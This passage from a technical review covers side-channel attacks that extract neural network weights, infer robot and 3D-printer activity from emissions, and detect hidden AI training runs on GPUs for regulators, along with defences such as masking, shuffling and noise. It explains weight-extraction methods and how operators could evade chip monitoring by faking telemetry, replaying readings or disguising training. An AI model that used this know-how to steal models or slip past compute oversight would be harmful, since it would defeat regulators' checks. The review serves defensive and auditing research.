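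Depth seems to matter far more than size. ResNet-18 has only slightly more weights than VGG-11, but the attack on it failed in the second-to-last layer even with ten times as many traces. That run took about 2,400 GPU hours, which Qaiss and colleagues price at more than $5,000.

They conclude that the number of traces grows exponentially with depth, but the evidence for a particular rate is weak. Within VGG-11, the second layer needed 500 traces, the third 1,000, the fourth 2,000 and the fifth 5,000. If the number kept doubling, the eleventh layer would need about 256,000, yet 20,000 were enough to copy the whole network. Based on the two complete copies, each extra layer multiplies the number by about 1.6, which would put ResNet-18 at roughly 2 million traces. That estimate could easily be wrong because the rate comes from only two networks.

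### Exact weights and useful copies

Someone who wants to sell a stolen picture classifier doesn't need its exact weights. For the eight-layer network, they could stop after 5,000 traces, which were enough to make an equally accurate copy.

Small errors often disappear as the network runs. If a total is negative in both the original and the copy, ReLU turns both into 0. Rounding also removes errors, for the same reason that it hides weights from the attacker. The researchers changed one weight to its nearest neighbour and found that, for more than 80% of inputs, the running total matched the original again within a few further additions.

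Approximate copies are also good enough for preparing further attacks. Qaiss and colleagues used them to design slightly altered pictures that the original network would misclassify. The copy from 5,000 traces worked about as well for this as the original, and better than a substitute network trained on similar pictures. Even a partial copy was useful, because an attacker can keep the recovered layers and train the rest, which took fewer labelled pictures than training a whole network.

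An attacker can also make an approximate copy without correlation power analysis. Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues (2024), in *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, use electromagnetic traces only to tell whether a neuron's total is positive or negative. As in Maji and colleagues' timing attack, they look for inputs at which the total crosses zero. They find each one by repeatedly halving the distance between two inputs that give opposite signs. Each such input gives one linear equation, and enough equations determine the neuron's weights up to a common scale.

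The copy of a network with 1.7 million parameters gave the same answer as the original for 93.2% of pictures. For a shortened version of MobileNet, a convolutional network designed for small devices, the figure was 88.4%. However, these results assume that the attacker always reads the sign correctly from a single trace. In actual measurements, one trace gave the right sign 85.9% of the time. Finding one equation takes about 40 readings, so only 0.2% of the equations would be right. A majority vote over 13 traces per reading raises the share of correct equations to 96%, but the 1.7-million-parameter network would then need roughly 870 million traces instead of about 67 million. Its weights would fill 6.9 megabytes, and the test board has 2 megabytes of flash memory, so the full attack on this network was probably a simulation.

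Errors also built up from layer to layer in this attack. In the shortened MobileNet, the largest error in a weight grew from about 0.000002 in the first layer to 0.05 in the last hidden layer. The simulated power attack probably avoids some of this build-up because it chooses each weight from a fixed list, so a slightly wrong input can still lead to the right weight.

### Adding realistic noise

When Qaiss and colleagues added random noise to their traces, even the approximate attack became much harder. With noise that had a standard deviation of 4 bit flips, a working copy of the eight-layer network took about 200,000 traces instead of 5,000. With 8 bit flips it took about 400,000, and with 16, even 800,000 were not enough.

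A real graphics processor is far noisier than that. The researchers estimated the noise in the *BarraCUDA* attack by simulating it with 12.24 million traces and adjusting the noise until the success rate was consistent with the original. The best match was a standard deviation of 850 bit flips. Random changes in a 16-bit register have a standard deviation of 2, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 2²/850², or about 0.000006. The smart card in Kocher's experiment had a ratio about 10,000 times higher.

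At this noise level, the attack recovered the exact values of 86% of the first layer's weights when the network had random weights and the attacker received the correct value of every earlier weight. When the researchers instead used a trained network and realistic pictures, and made the attacker rely on its own earlier guesses, the share fell to 34% in the first layer and under 2% in the second. They changed all three conditions together, so it's unclear which mattered most. They also report only exact matches, and some of the wrong weights may have been close enough to be useful.

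How long a complete copy would take is very uncertain. The noise is about 53 times the level at which 800,000 traces were not enough. If the number of traces needed rises in proportion to the noise, the eight-layer network would need at least 42 million. If it rises with the square of the noise, as it does when an attacker averages traces, the minimum is about 2.3 billion. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey of these attacks, says that *BarraCUDA* recorded about 15 million traces in 10 days. At that rate, the attacker would need at least a month in the first case and about four years in the second.

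A better attack could reduce these numbers. In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues predicted the activity of many threads together and combined several moments from each trace, but the simulation does neither. The noise estimate is also based on matching a single experiment on one Jetson module.

### When many multipliers share an input

The simulation also leaves out parallel computation. Brosch and colleagues found that the attack on a whole chip's power should in theory fail when more than about 15 multipliers share an input, and that on a real FPGA it failed at eight. Ciphers don't have this protection, because the parallel parts of a cipher circuit usually process different data, so their power averages out over many traces.

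As the number of multipliers grows, the correct weight's correlation with total power levels off at roughly 0.4 to 0.5. In the noise-free simulation, the attack needed a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 0.045 on average.

The FPGA measurements were difficult even with one multiplier. Power from loading the next input hid the first multiplication, so the researchers had to guess the first two weights together, from 65,536 possible pairs. They needed about 20,000 traces. With all 100,000 traces, the correct pair had a correlation of about 0.79, barely above the 0.77 of the best wrong pair.

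Brosch and colleagues also say that the attack works equally well whatever the values of the weights, whereas Qaiss and colleagues found a difference between random and trained networks. These findings can both be right, because Brosch and colleagues fed random inputs directly into a single layer and used 8-bit integers, whose sums fitted in the register without rounding. In a deep network, the weights affect the attack mainly by determining how much the inputs to later layers vary.

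### Which earlier claims still hold

None of this weakens attacks that recover a model's architecture, because they don't depend on separating neighbouring weights. Qaiss and colleagues assume that the attacker already knows the architecture, which presupposes that such attacks work.

The evidence that early layers can be recovered also holds, although the recovery rates measured on random weights are probably too high for trained networks. Batina and colleagues' copy of a digit-recognition network remains plausible too, because it was an approximate copy of a fairly shallow network, and the new results suggest that such copies can be as accurate as the original.

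Even without noise, the attack could not finish recovering a network with 21 layers, which contradicts their broader claim that the method would work on any number of layers with effort growing only in proportion to the network's size. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 transformer layers, each containing several matrix multiplications. Qaiss and colleagues think a practical attack on a full model will need new techniques, not just cleaner measurements.

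Robots may be somewhat easier targets than these results suggest, because small computers often run networks that use 8-bit integers. Integer sums don't lose small contributions to rounding as floating-point sums do, so one of the two main obstacles might largely disappear. The other would remain, because inputs to deeper layers would still vary less. Qaiss and colleagues did not test how far an attacker could get with integer weights.

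## Using emissions to verify what robots and AI chips are doing

An auditor needs far less information from a trace than a thief who wants a network's weights. The auditor only has to recognise an activity, such as an arm lifting a part or a chip training a model, and compare it with what the operator claims. Emissions are also preferable to the machine's own report, because anyone who controls the software can make it report whatever they like. To change the current the machine draws, they have to change what the machine does or tamper with the meter.

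The best-known case of a false report is Stuxnet, malware that destroyed thousands of centrifuges. It changed their speed while replaying earlier, normal readings to the monitoring system, so a detector that relied on those readings would have found nothing wrong (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2024, *Deception-Resistant Stochastic Manufacturing for Automated Production Lines*). Four years after Stuxnet's discovery, *Detecting Malicious Software Execution in Programmable Logic Controllers Using Power Fingerprinting* proposed monitoring the power use or electromagnetic emissions of the small computers that run factory machinery. *Detecting control system misbehavior by fingerprinting programmable logic controller functionality* describes a similar method that uses an attached high-frequency meter to show what such a computer is doing and when an attack may have changed it.

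### Checking a robot's movements against its power

*Detecting replay attacks against industrial robots via power fingerprinting* (Pu, He and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to robot arms. In a replay attack, the attacker loads malicious code onto the robot and sends the monitoring system a recording of normal movement. Their detector, PIDS, is a module installed on the robot's power line. It calculates how much power the reported movements should take, measures how much the robot is drawing, and raises an alarm if the two don't match.

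The comparison works because movement and power are physically linked. For a single joint motor, ignoring smaller losses, the electrical power is

P = τω + I²R

where τ is the torque, ω the speed of rotation in radians per second, I the current and R the resistance of the windings. The first term is the mechanical work and the second is heat. A joint that exerts 40 newton-metres while turning at 1.5 radians per second does 60 watts of mechanical work. If the monitoring system is receiving a recording in which that joint is at rest, the meter will show at least 60 watts that the report can't explain.

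Some influences on torque, such as friction, are hard to calculate from first principles, so Pu and colleagues combined a physical analysis with a model learned from data. A meter on the power line also measures only the total for all the joints, so many different movements could produce the same reading at a given moment, though they are much less likely to produce the same readings over a whole cycle.

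The tests used three industrial arms from different manufacturers (an ABB IRB120, a KUKA KR6 R700 and a Universal Robots UR5) and more than 2,000 operating cycles. PIDS detected 96.5% of replay attacks on average and 99.9% at best, with a delay of 0.1 seconds. *Fingerprinting Movements of Industrial Robots for Replay Attack Detection* (Pu, He and colleagues, 2022), a journal version, reports the same rates. These are some of the strongest results for any robot side channel, because the researchers measured complete industrial arms instead of a desktop model.

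False alarms would also matter in a factory. A detector that made ten checks a second and wrongly raised an alarm in 0.1% of them would stop the line 36 times an hour. Small changes would probably be hard to detect too. An arm that places a part 2 mm out of position follows almost the same path and uses almost the same power, so a power meter might miss a change that ruins the product.

Yang and colleagues, who include several of the PIDS researchers, compare earlier detectors in a table and don't credit PIDS with resisting this kind of deception. They don't explain the omission, which is puzzling because PIDS was designed for exactly this attack. Their own method needs no meter. It keeps changing the timing of individual manufacturing steps while holding the total cycle time constant, then checks whether the reported data contain the new timings, which an old recording would lack. Over more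 than 12,500 cycles on two test production lines, the method detected over 99.1% of attacks with a false-alarm rate below 0.1%. However, it can be slow to catch a hijacked robot arm. It can take up to 1.2 cycles to respond, which is about 36 seconds on one of the test lines, where a cycle lasts about 30 seconds.

### Listening for the right movement

Sound is easier to collect than power because nobody has to touch the robot's wiring. In *WaveVerif*, Erdogan, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025) assume that an attacker has taken over the robot's software, and they use the robot's sound to check whether it carried out the command it received. They suggest that a floor manager could leave a tablet near the robot to record it. The team includes all three researchers behind the earlier acoustic attack on the uArm Swift Pro, and they tested the defence on the same model of desktop arm.

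They recorded the arm with a smartphone, cut the recordings into one-second pieces and trained four types of classifier to recognise seven movements. For the baseline movements of 1 mm at 12.5 mm per second, accuracy ranged from 80% to 85%, compared with 75% in the earlier attack. Recall varied widely between movements. With a fully connected neural network, one of the two best classifiers, it was 95% or higher for movement along X, Y or Z alone and along X and Y together, but only 68% for X and Z, 61% for Y and Z, and 80% for all three axes.

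The table shows how the conditions affected another classifier, a support vector machine. The speed figures are average recall across the seven movements, and the rest are overall accuracy.

| What changed | Setting | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 mm at 12.5 mm/s | 83% |
| Distance moved | 2 mm | 89% |
| | 5 mm | 91% |
| | 10 mm | 87% |
| | 25 mm | 84% |
| | 50 mm | 92% |
| Speed | 25 mm/s | 76% |
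| | 50 mm/s | 77% |
| | 75 mm/s | 82% |
| | 100 mm/s | 83% |
| Distance to microphone | 30 cm | 85% |
| | 50 cm | 88% |
| | 1 m | 83% |

Neither distance has a consistent effect. All four classifiers did best with the microphone at 50 cm, although the sound should be louder at 30 cm. Some results may come from the same recordings. The support vector machine's precision and recall at the baseline match its results at 1 metre in 13 of 14 figures, so the baseline recordings were probably made at 1 metre. The recurrent network's figures for 25 and 50 mm per second also match in 13 of 14 cases. Erdogan and colleagues call this match interesting, but separate recordings would hardly ever agree so closely.

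The classifiers identified four whole tasks (pushing, pulling, picking and placing, and packing) with 74% to 86% accuracy. The earlier attack was 64% accurate and recognised only 16% of pushes, whereas the best of the new classifiers recognised 88%. Filtering out background noise didn't help. Most of the arm's sound energy lay below 1 kHz, but removing everything above 1 kHz lowered the best baseline accuracy from 85% to 79%, so the higher frequencies must also contain useful information.

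Recognising a movement is only part of verifying it. If a classifier is 85% accurate and its errors are independent, a robot that performs ten movements correctly has about an 80% chance of triggering at least one false alarm. Erdogan and colleagues used only one arm and didn't test a robot that disobeyed its commands, either by making another of the seven movements or by doing something else. They also don't say whether pieces of the same recording appeared in both the training and test data, so the test may have been easier than one using recordings from a new day. For now, there is much better evidence that PIDS can catch a compromised robot.

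### Why auditors want to detect training

Auditors of AI chips usually want to know whether a chip is training a model or running an existing one, which is called inference. Several proposals for regulating AI would restrict large training runs or require developers to report them, but would not regulate inference. US Executive Order 14110, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, required developers to report any training run of more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. A regulator who can't tell training from inference has to rely on developers to report such runs accurately.

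Training and inference use the same chips and many of the same calculations. Inference only requires a forward pass, which calculates an output from an input. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight affected the error, and an optimiser update, which uses that result to change the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so training on a given amount of text takes about three times as much computation as running inference on it.

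That ratio isn't enough to tell whether a chip is training, because an auditor doesn't know how much text the chip has processed. A chip that reads three pages can use as much energy as one that trains on a single page. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tried another simple measure, the number of operations per byte moved to or from memory. Of 286 configurations that involved no training, 101 fell within the range typical of training. The auditor therefore needs to look at how the activity changes over time.

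### Readings from the chip itself

Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that NVIDIA graphics processors (GPUs) already provide to software, including power, temperature, clock speeds, memory use and the traffic between the GPU and the rest of the computer. They sampled each reading once per second on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a data-centre chip. Of the 1,404 runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

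The researchers divided the recordings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 statistics for each. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, classified each window as training or not. It was right 98.2% of the time. When they left one GPU model out of the training data and tested the classifier on that model, accuracy was over 99%.

The classifier's usefulness depends on how rare secret training is. It caught 98.9% of training windows and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the others. If 1 chip in 100 were secretly training, the classifier would correctly flag about 99 chips out of 10,000 and wrongly flag about 300, so only about a quarter of the flagged chips would be training. Watching for longer would remove some false alarms, but if the classifier mistakes an unusual inference program for training once, it may well do so every time. A flag is therefore a good reason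 to ask the operator for an explanation, but it is poor evidence of a violation by itself.

*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* handles unfamiliar programs with a classifier that learns a single class of work and tests whether a new power trace belongs to it, rather than learning to separate several known kinds. This may suit auditors better because they can't collect examples of everything else a data centre might run.

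All these readings pass through software that the operator may control, and an operator who does could return false values or replay readings from a permitted job, as Stuxnet did with the centrifuges. Rahman and Tajdari therefore call for three protections: a tamper-resistant path for reading the sensors, a digital signature on the readings, and a check that nobody has replaced the monitoring program. Their 98.2% figure assumes that these protections exist and work. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) uses timed test calculations instead of the chip's own counters, since a chip that is busy with other work responds differently.

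An independent meter is a more direct check. Rahman and Tajdari compared the power reported by a desktop GPU with readings from a smart plug that measured the whole computer. For 13 ordinary workloads, the relationship was

wall power ≈ 0.97 × reported GPU power + 76 watts

with a typical error of 38 watts. If the GPU reports 200 watts, the plug should read about 270. If it is really using 300, the plug should read about 367, a difference of 97 watts or two and a half times the typical error. The plug would expose a large lie but probably not a small one, and it couldn't reveal which program was responsible. Rahman now plans to add current, magnetic, sound and heat sensors to a set of GPUs, according to Manifund's *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, a page on a research-funding site.

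### A current probe on an H200

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, built a detector that uses no data from the chip's software. They put a Rogowski probe around the supply cables of an NVIDIA H200, a data-centre GPU, without cutting them. The probe is a flexible coil that picks up the magnetic field of a changing current. It doesn't respond to variations slower than about 34 Hz, so it can't measure average power, but it follows rapid changes that once-a-second readings miss.

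They recorded 930 traces, each five seconds long, at a nominal 10 million samples per second. Seventeen published language models, with 4 billion to 21 billion parameters, supplied 680 of the traces:

- 170 of inference
- 170 of full fine-tuning, which updates all of an existing model's weights
- 170 of LoRA training, which updates only a small set of added weights
- 170 of gradient accumulation, which processes several batches of text before each update

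The other 250 recordings came from 25 workloads unrelated to AI models, including sorting, copying memory, basic matrix arithmetic and leaving the chip idle. The researchers recorded each workload ten times, reloading the model each time so that leftover effects of an earlier run couldn't reveal the answer.

As in the telemetry study, the detector works in two stages. The first classifies whether the chip is running an AI model, and the second whether it is training. The detector uses 30 measurements from each trace, mostly of how the signal's power is distributed across frequencies. None depends on the signal's overall strength, so the detector can't identify training just by its higher current draw.

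On models absent from its training data, the detector was 97% accurate, compared with 55% for always guessing "training". The macro-averaged F1 score, which counts the three classes equally, was 0.955. Since training supplied more than half the traces, the slightly lower F1 suggests that the detector made more of its mistakes on the two smaller classes. Three of the seventeen models also belong to the Qwen3 family, so the detector could be tested on one of them after training on close relatives.

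The high sampling rate was largely unnecessary. Nearly all the signal's power lay below 20 kHz, and the detector was still 94.6% accurate at 38,000 samples per second. Ordinary audio equipment records faster than that, so an auditor could probably use a much cheaper recorder.

### Why the optimiser update marks training

Gargiulo and Kulp found the optimiser update the easiest of the three parts of a training step to recognise. They expect its speed to depend on how fast the chip can move data to and from memory. While the chip waits for data, its arithmetic circuits are mostly idle, so it draws less current.

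A rough calculation shows how long the dip might last. Suppose a model has 8 billion weights and stores each number in 2 bytes. Adam, a common optimiser, keeps two running averages for every weight. For each update, the chip reads the weight, its gradient (the result of the backward pass) and both averages, then writes back the new weight and averages. That makes seven numbers, or 14 bytes, per weight and 112 gigabytes in total. At the H200's rated memory speed of 4.8 terabytes per second, moving that data takes about 23 milliseconds.

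The forward and backward passes take about 6 operations per weight for each token, so a batch of 4,096 tokens needs about 200 trillion operations, which would take half a second at 400 trillion operations per second. The trace would therefore show about half a second of heavy computation, then a 23-millisecond dip, in a repeating pattern. One reading per second is too slow to show the dip, but 38,000 samples per second would give almost 900 samples during it.

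Gargiulo and Kulp also tested deliberate disguise. In the hardest case, it lowered detection to between 48% and 88%, even after the detector had trained on other disguises. Adding a rule raised detection to at least 98%.

The inference recordings cover prefill but not decoding, the phase in which a model writes its reply. Decoding, like an optimiser update, is limited by memory speed, so its current may resemble an update's more than prefill current does. A busy chatbot alternates between prefill and decoding, and an auditor would need to know how often the detector mistakes this alternation for training. Rahman and Tajdari did include language models that generate text, but their results come from slower readings and different features, so they don't establish that error rate for the current probe.

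### From one chip to a data centre

All the traces came from a single H200. The telemetry results give some reason to expect the method to work on other GPU models, but nobody has tested this detector on a second H200 or on a chip with a different design. A large training run would also behave differently from a model that fits on one chip. At 400 trillion operations per second per chip, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take 30,000 chips about three months, and those chips would spend part of their time exchanging data. Rahman and Tajdari tested up to eight GPUs in one computer and found training easier to detect on several GPUs than on one, but they didn't test a cluster of computers.

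Auditors would need physical access to install the probes, and Gargiulo and Kulp think continuous on-site monitoring would probably be needed too. Auditors have to know that each probe is still on the right cable and that nobody has altered its output. The current is hard to fake, but once the meter records a reading, that reading needs the same protection as the chip's own report. Probing every chip in a large data centre would be expensive, so random inspections or one meter for each rack may be more practical. Neither study tested whether a rack's combined current still reveals what the individual chips are doing.

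The operator also gives up some confidentiality. Rahman and Tajdari call their method privacy-preserving because its classifier doesn't read weights, training data or users' text, but the *Energon* attack used the same kind of power and temperature readings to identify models. A faster current probe carries more risk. Gargiulo and Kulp themselves list attacks that recover network architectures and weights from physical signals. They also list attacks, including one from a study Kulp co-wrote, that reconstruct users' text from which parts of a mixture-of-experts model each token activates.

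Recording only low frequencies would reduce the risk, and on Gargiulo and Kulp's data it would lower accuracy by about two percentage points. Horvath and colleagues saw no leakage of a Jetson's weights below 5 billion samples per second, so a recorder that takes 38,000 samples per second is unlikely to expose an H200's weights. It could still expose the model's architecture, which Gao and colleagues recovered from an Intel processor with only 1,000 energy readings per second. A meter could instead analyse each trace, delete it and send the auditor only the word "training" or "inference". The operator and the auditor would then both have to trust the meter, and the auditor would have no trace to examine if the operator disputed the result.

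## Defences and how well they hold

An auditor can agree to record less than the meter can capture, but a thief will not, so protection has to come from the machine or its surroundings. Sanjaya and colleagues sort defences by whether engineers build them into the algorithm, the logic or the circuit. Sorting them by what they change is also useful. Masking randomises the values a chip processes, hiding makes the emission less informative, and access restrictions keep the observer away from the signal.

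### Masking

In correlation power analysis, the attacker uses a known input and a guessed weight to predict the result of a calculation. Masking prevents that prediction. Before each calculation, the chip draws a random number r and splits the input x into two shares, r and x − r. It does the arithmetic on each share separately and adds the results at the end.

Suppose a neuron has inputs of 9 and 4 and weights of 1 and −1, so the total should be 5. The chip draws the random numbers 6 and 11 and subtracts them from the inputs, leaving 3 and −7.

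| | First input × 1 | Second input × −1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shares | 6 | −11 | −5 |
| Remainders | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Both added together | 9 | −4 | 5 |

On the next run, the chip might pick 14 and 2 as its random numbers. The two totals are then 12 and −7, which again add up to 5. Even an attacker who guesses both weights correctly can't predict these totals without knowing the random numbers.

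In *MaskedNet*, Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu (2019) describe the first use of masking to protect a neural network from power analysis. They built a digit-recognition network on an FPGA, with weights of 1 or −1 and up to 1,024 additions running at once. According to their abstract, an attack on the unprotected circuit can succeed with 200 traces, but their experiment on the weights needed 40,000 to 45,000. The masked version took 2.8 times as long to run and used 2.3 times the circuit area.

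Masking is harder to apply to a neural network than to a cipher because the network's arithmetic keeps the sign of each result. Cipher arithmetic usually wraps around, so with 8-bit numbers, 20 − 50 gives 226 instead of −30. Subtracting a random r between 0 and 255 then makes every result in that range equally likely, whatever the input. Without wrapping, the result is negative 92% of the time for a pixel value of 20, but only 21% of the time for 200. A weight of −1 reverses the sign, so an attacker who knows the pixel value can use the sign bit to test guesses of the weight. *MaskedNet* handled this bit with circuits intended to hide its value, which require precise control over the chip's layout.

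### Why activation functions are expensive to mask

In the example, ReLU should leave the total of 5 unchanged. If the chip applies ReLU to each share separately, it gets 0 and 10, which add up to 10. The chip has to determine the sign of the true total without computing that total openly.

The usual solution is to mask individual bits. The chip splits a bit a into a₀ and a₁, so that a = a₀ ⊕ a₁, where ⊕ (XOR) gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. Multiplying two masked bits then takes four multiplications instead of one:

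ab = a₀b₀ ⊕ a₀b₁ ⊕ a₁b₀ ⊕ a₁b₁

The two middle products mix shares from both halves, so the chip combines each with the same fresh random bit before using either product. The circuit also needs extra registers, because signals that arrive at slightly different times can briefly recombine the shares. Finding the sign of a masked total takes many of these steps.

The *MaskedNet* team's next design, *BoMaNet* (2020), masked every operation in the network in this way, including the additions. It ran only 3.5% slower than an unprotected circuit but was 5.9 times as large. *ModuloNET* (Dubey, Ahmad and colleagues, 2022) changed the network to suit the defence. Its additions wrap around as in a cipher, so the chip can mask them by simple splitting and needs bitwise masking mainly for activation functions and the final comparison. Accuracy fell by less than 0.5% on handwritten digits and less than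 1% on small photographs.

*ModuloNET* ran at about the same speed as *BoMaNet* and used 34.2% less of one of the FPGA's two main logic resources and 42.6% less of the other. If those savings applied to all of *BoMaNet*'s area, *ModuloNET* would be about three and a half times as large as an unprotected circuit. Both are FPGA designs for binary networks, so their results are little help in estimating the overhead of masking a large language model or a robot's vision software on a graphics processor. *ModuloNET* also assumes that the attacker knows the architecture, and it excludes profiled attacks.

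An attacker can try to defeat two-share masking by combining readings from two moments, one for each share. The number of traces needed then rises roughly with 1/SNR² instead of 1/SNR. That is roughly 17 times as many traces for the smart-card bit in Kocher's experiment, with an SNR of about 0.06, and roughly 170,000 times as many at the noise level estimated for the *BarraCUDA* attack. Masking therefore adds far more protection to a chip that is already noisy. More shares would make the attack harder still, but add more overhead.

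### Constant time, shuffling and delays

Attacks that use timing are often the cheapest, so many hiding techniques address timing first. After recovering weights from running times, Maji and colleagues rewrote the operations that leaked. Their ReLU code follows the same steps whether the total is positive or negative. It copies the sign bit into every position and inverts the result, which gives all 0s for a negative total and all 1s for a positive one. It then keeps the bits of the total that line up with a 1. For 123 (01111011), the pattern is 11111111 and the output is 123. For −123 (10000101), the pattern is 00000000 and the output is 0.

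They also removed the variation in floating-point multiplication by storing all the weights in a layer on one scale. For example, weights of 1.75 × 2⁰, −1.32 × 2⁻¹ and 1 × 2⁻² become 1.75, −0.66 and 0.25, and the chip no longer has to adjust an exponent after each step. Multiplication took about twice as long on the ATmega328P, but addition became simpler, so a series of multiplications and additions slowed down by less. Each weight also took three bytes instead of four.

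The new code still leaked through power. Correlation power analysis recovered a weight's sign from the top byte of the product and its size from the bottom byte. The new ReLU leaked even more obviously, because its pattern is either all 0s or all 1s, which differ as much as possible in Hamming weight. The t-test distinguished positive totals from negative ones after little more than 25 measurements.

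Shuffling randomises the order of a neuron's multiplications, so the attacker doesn't know which part of the trace belongs to which weight. With 784 multiplications, a weight appears in any given slot only once in 784 runs on average. If the attacker adds up the readings from all the slots, the total always includes the weight's contribution, but independent noise grows by a factor of √784, or 28. The attack is still possible, but it needs roughly 784 (28²) times as many traces.

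Shuffling also doesn't stop an attacker from identifying the activation function by its running time, according to *A Desynchronization-Based Countermeasure Against Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks* (2023), which proposes adding random delays to the activation functions. *Side-Channel Analysis of OpenVINO-based Neural Network Models* (Jap, Breier and colleagues, 2024) puts the extra running time at 2.8% to 11% for a layer of 4,096 neurons.

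An attacker can average out random delays over many runs unless the designer chooses the delays to make the activation functions' average times equal. Batina and colleagues measured an average of 185 microseconds for tanh and 189 for sigmoid. A random delay of 0 to 200 microseconds has a standard deviation of about 58, which easily hides the 4-microsecond difference in a single run. Over 10,000 runs, the uncertainty in the average falls below 1 microsecond, and the attacker can tell the two functions apart again.

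### Noise and shielding

The t-statistic shows how much protection noise provides. If two groups of n traces have the same standard deviation s and their averages differ by d, the number of traces per group needed to reach a given t is

n = 2t²s²/d²

Halving the signal or doubling the noise halves d, so n is four times as large. In the smart-card experiment, the averages differed by 5 units and the standard deviation was about 10.2. The table shows how many traces it would take to reach the usual threshold of 4.5 if a defence weakened that signal.

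| Signal remaining | Difference between averages | Traces per group |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5 units | 170 |
| Half | 2.5 units | 680 |
| One tenth | 0.5 units | 17,000 |
| One hundredth | 0.05 units | 1.7 million |

Even the defence in the table's last row may not protect a network's weights, because Horvath and colleagues recorded up to 20 million traces of a Jetson Nano in 10 days. A cipher's user can change the key before an attacker has collected enough traces, but a manufacturer can't easily replace a trained network every few hours. Noise better protects a private input that the attacker can record only once. Generating noise also drains a mobile robot's battery.

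A metal shield weakens the magnetic and radio signals that reach an observer. A reduction of 20 decibels cuts the amplitude to a tenth, so the attacker may need 100 times as many traces, but only if most of the noise comes from the receiver or from outside the shield. The shield weakens noise from the chip's other circuits as much as it weakens the signal, so the ratio of the signal to that noise stays the same.

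Shields need openings for cables and cooling air, and they don't stop someone from clamping a sensor around the battery cable or opening the case. A mobile robot would also have to carry its shield everywhere.

### Smoothing out heat

Dey, Singh and colleagues (*DATE*, 2020) tested whether a steadier temperature makes a chip harder to spy on. On a Samsung Galaxy Note9 phone, the fast processor cores encrypted a text file using one of four common passwords, while a program on a slow core read their temperature. They recorded 500 runs for each password, turned the readings into graphs and trained an image classifier to recognise the password. They repeated the attack on an Odroid XU4, a single-board computer.

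One defence first runs each application at different clock speeds, then selects the speed and temperature limit that keep the temperature steadiest while meeting a deadline. When the application runs again, the defence applies these settings and lowers the speed further if the chip gets too hot.

With the defence on, the classifier's accuracy fell from 36.5% to 25.25% on the phone and from 52% to 29.5% on the board. Guessing would score 25% on average. With 400 test recordings per device, guessing would score 29.5% or higher only about 2% of the time, so the board may still have been leaking a little.

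Temperature identified the password, which is surprising because the encryption performs the same steps for every key. If the researchers recorded all the runs for one password before the next, the classifier may have been detecting slow changes in the room's temperature. Their description of the experiment doesn't rule this out.

Dey and colleagues also claim that DATE makes a device up to 139% "more secure", based on a score they invented. The score is 1 divided by the sum of the largest temperature rise, the largest difference between cores and the number of temperature cycles. This sum mixes degrees with a count, and the count dominates, making up 271 of a total of about 286 in one test with DATE. The score measures how steady the temperature is, but there's no evidence that doubling it halves an attacker's success.

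### Restricting access

The phone attack needed only permission to read a temperature sensor, so withdrawing that permission would stop it. But the computer's power management needs these readings to prevent overheating, and DATE needs them too. A robot's software might also use them to postpone a demanding task until the computer has cooled.

The operating system can reserve detailed readings for the programs that control cooling and give other programs a coarser version, such as a temperature rounded to the nearest 5 degrees and updated every ten seconds. In the *DeepTheft* experiments, an average layer lasted about a second, so a power reading every ten seconds would blur about ten layers together. Coarser readings would do less to stop *Energon*, which only had to distinguish a few models using two minutes of readings, because larger models still draw more power on average. After restricting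 one reading, the owner also has to check whether others reveal the same information. Auditors who rely on telemetry would need separate, authorised access to it.

Physical access is harder to restrict for robots than for servers in a locked data centre, because a company that sells robots hands the hardware to every customer, including any who want to copy the neural network inside. Dubey and colleagues say that edge devices are the main targets of power analysis because they are easy to access physically.

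### Disguising a printer's movements

Software permissions don't reduce motor noise, but a 3D printer can change its movements to mislead a listener, much as a robot's planner can alter a path to disguise its destination. *QuietPrint* continues each line past the edge of the object without printing, then brings the head back. Someone who reconstructs the path from sound should get a shape larger than the real object.

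A 3D printer's motors make a sharp noise when the print head changes direction, and the fans on the head sound louder as it approaches the microphone. One defence alters both clues by physically moving the head beyond the object's edges. In the simplest version, the head extends every line to the edge of a surrounding rectangle. For a triangle that fills half the rectangle, the distance outside the object equals the distance inside it, and the head covers the outside distance twice, so printing takes three times as long. An improved version searches for a smaller shape that still differs enough from the original. It added 143 seconds (55%) to the 258-second print of a three-layer key.

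The researchers tested the defence on one printer, recording it with a laptop's built-in microphone. Their own reconstruction method recovered the key's outer shape but missed its teeth. They also trained a model on 300 short recordings to find the points where the head left the object. Its predictions had an average error of about 34% and a correlation of 0.4 with the true positions, so the researchers concluded that an attacker could not find these points.

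That conclusion is too strong, because a correlation of 0.4 means the model found some information. Neighbouring layers often have nearly the same outline, so an attacker could average the estimates across them. If the errors were independent, averaging 100 layers would cut them to a tenth. *QuietPrint* also does not change other signals. Gatlin and colleagues used the filament motor's current to tell printing from empty travel, which is the distinction this defence has to hide.

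An alternative is to play noise through a speaker behind the printer. *QuietPrint* describes this as effective but puts the cost at about €1,000.

### Noise cancellation and print time

Some commercial 3D printers already adjust the current in their motors to reduce noise, though this is meant for quietness, not security. *Side-Channel Attacks Survive Noise Cancellation in 3D Printers* analyses a public set of 144 paired sound and vibration recordings from two Bambu Lab printers. Each printer made each of 12 objects six times. The classifier had to identify which object was being printed, so random guessing would be 8.33% accurate.

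| What the attacker recorded | Objects identified |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds of sound | 6.94% |
| 30 seconds of sound | 11.11% |
| 60 seconds of sound | 27.08% |
| Eight 30-second samples spread across the print | 40.28% |
| Print duration alone | 63.89% |

The result for 30 seconds of sound is statistically indistinguishable from guessing, but the result for 60 seconds is well above chance. The figure for eight samples is harder to interpret, because the samples' positions depend on the print's duration and may therefore reveal it.

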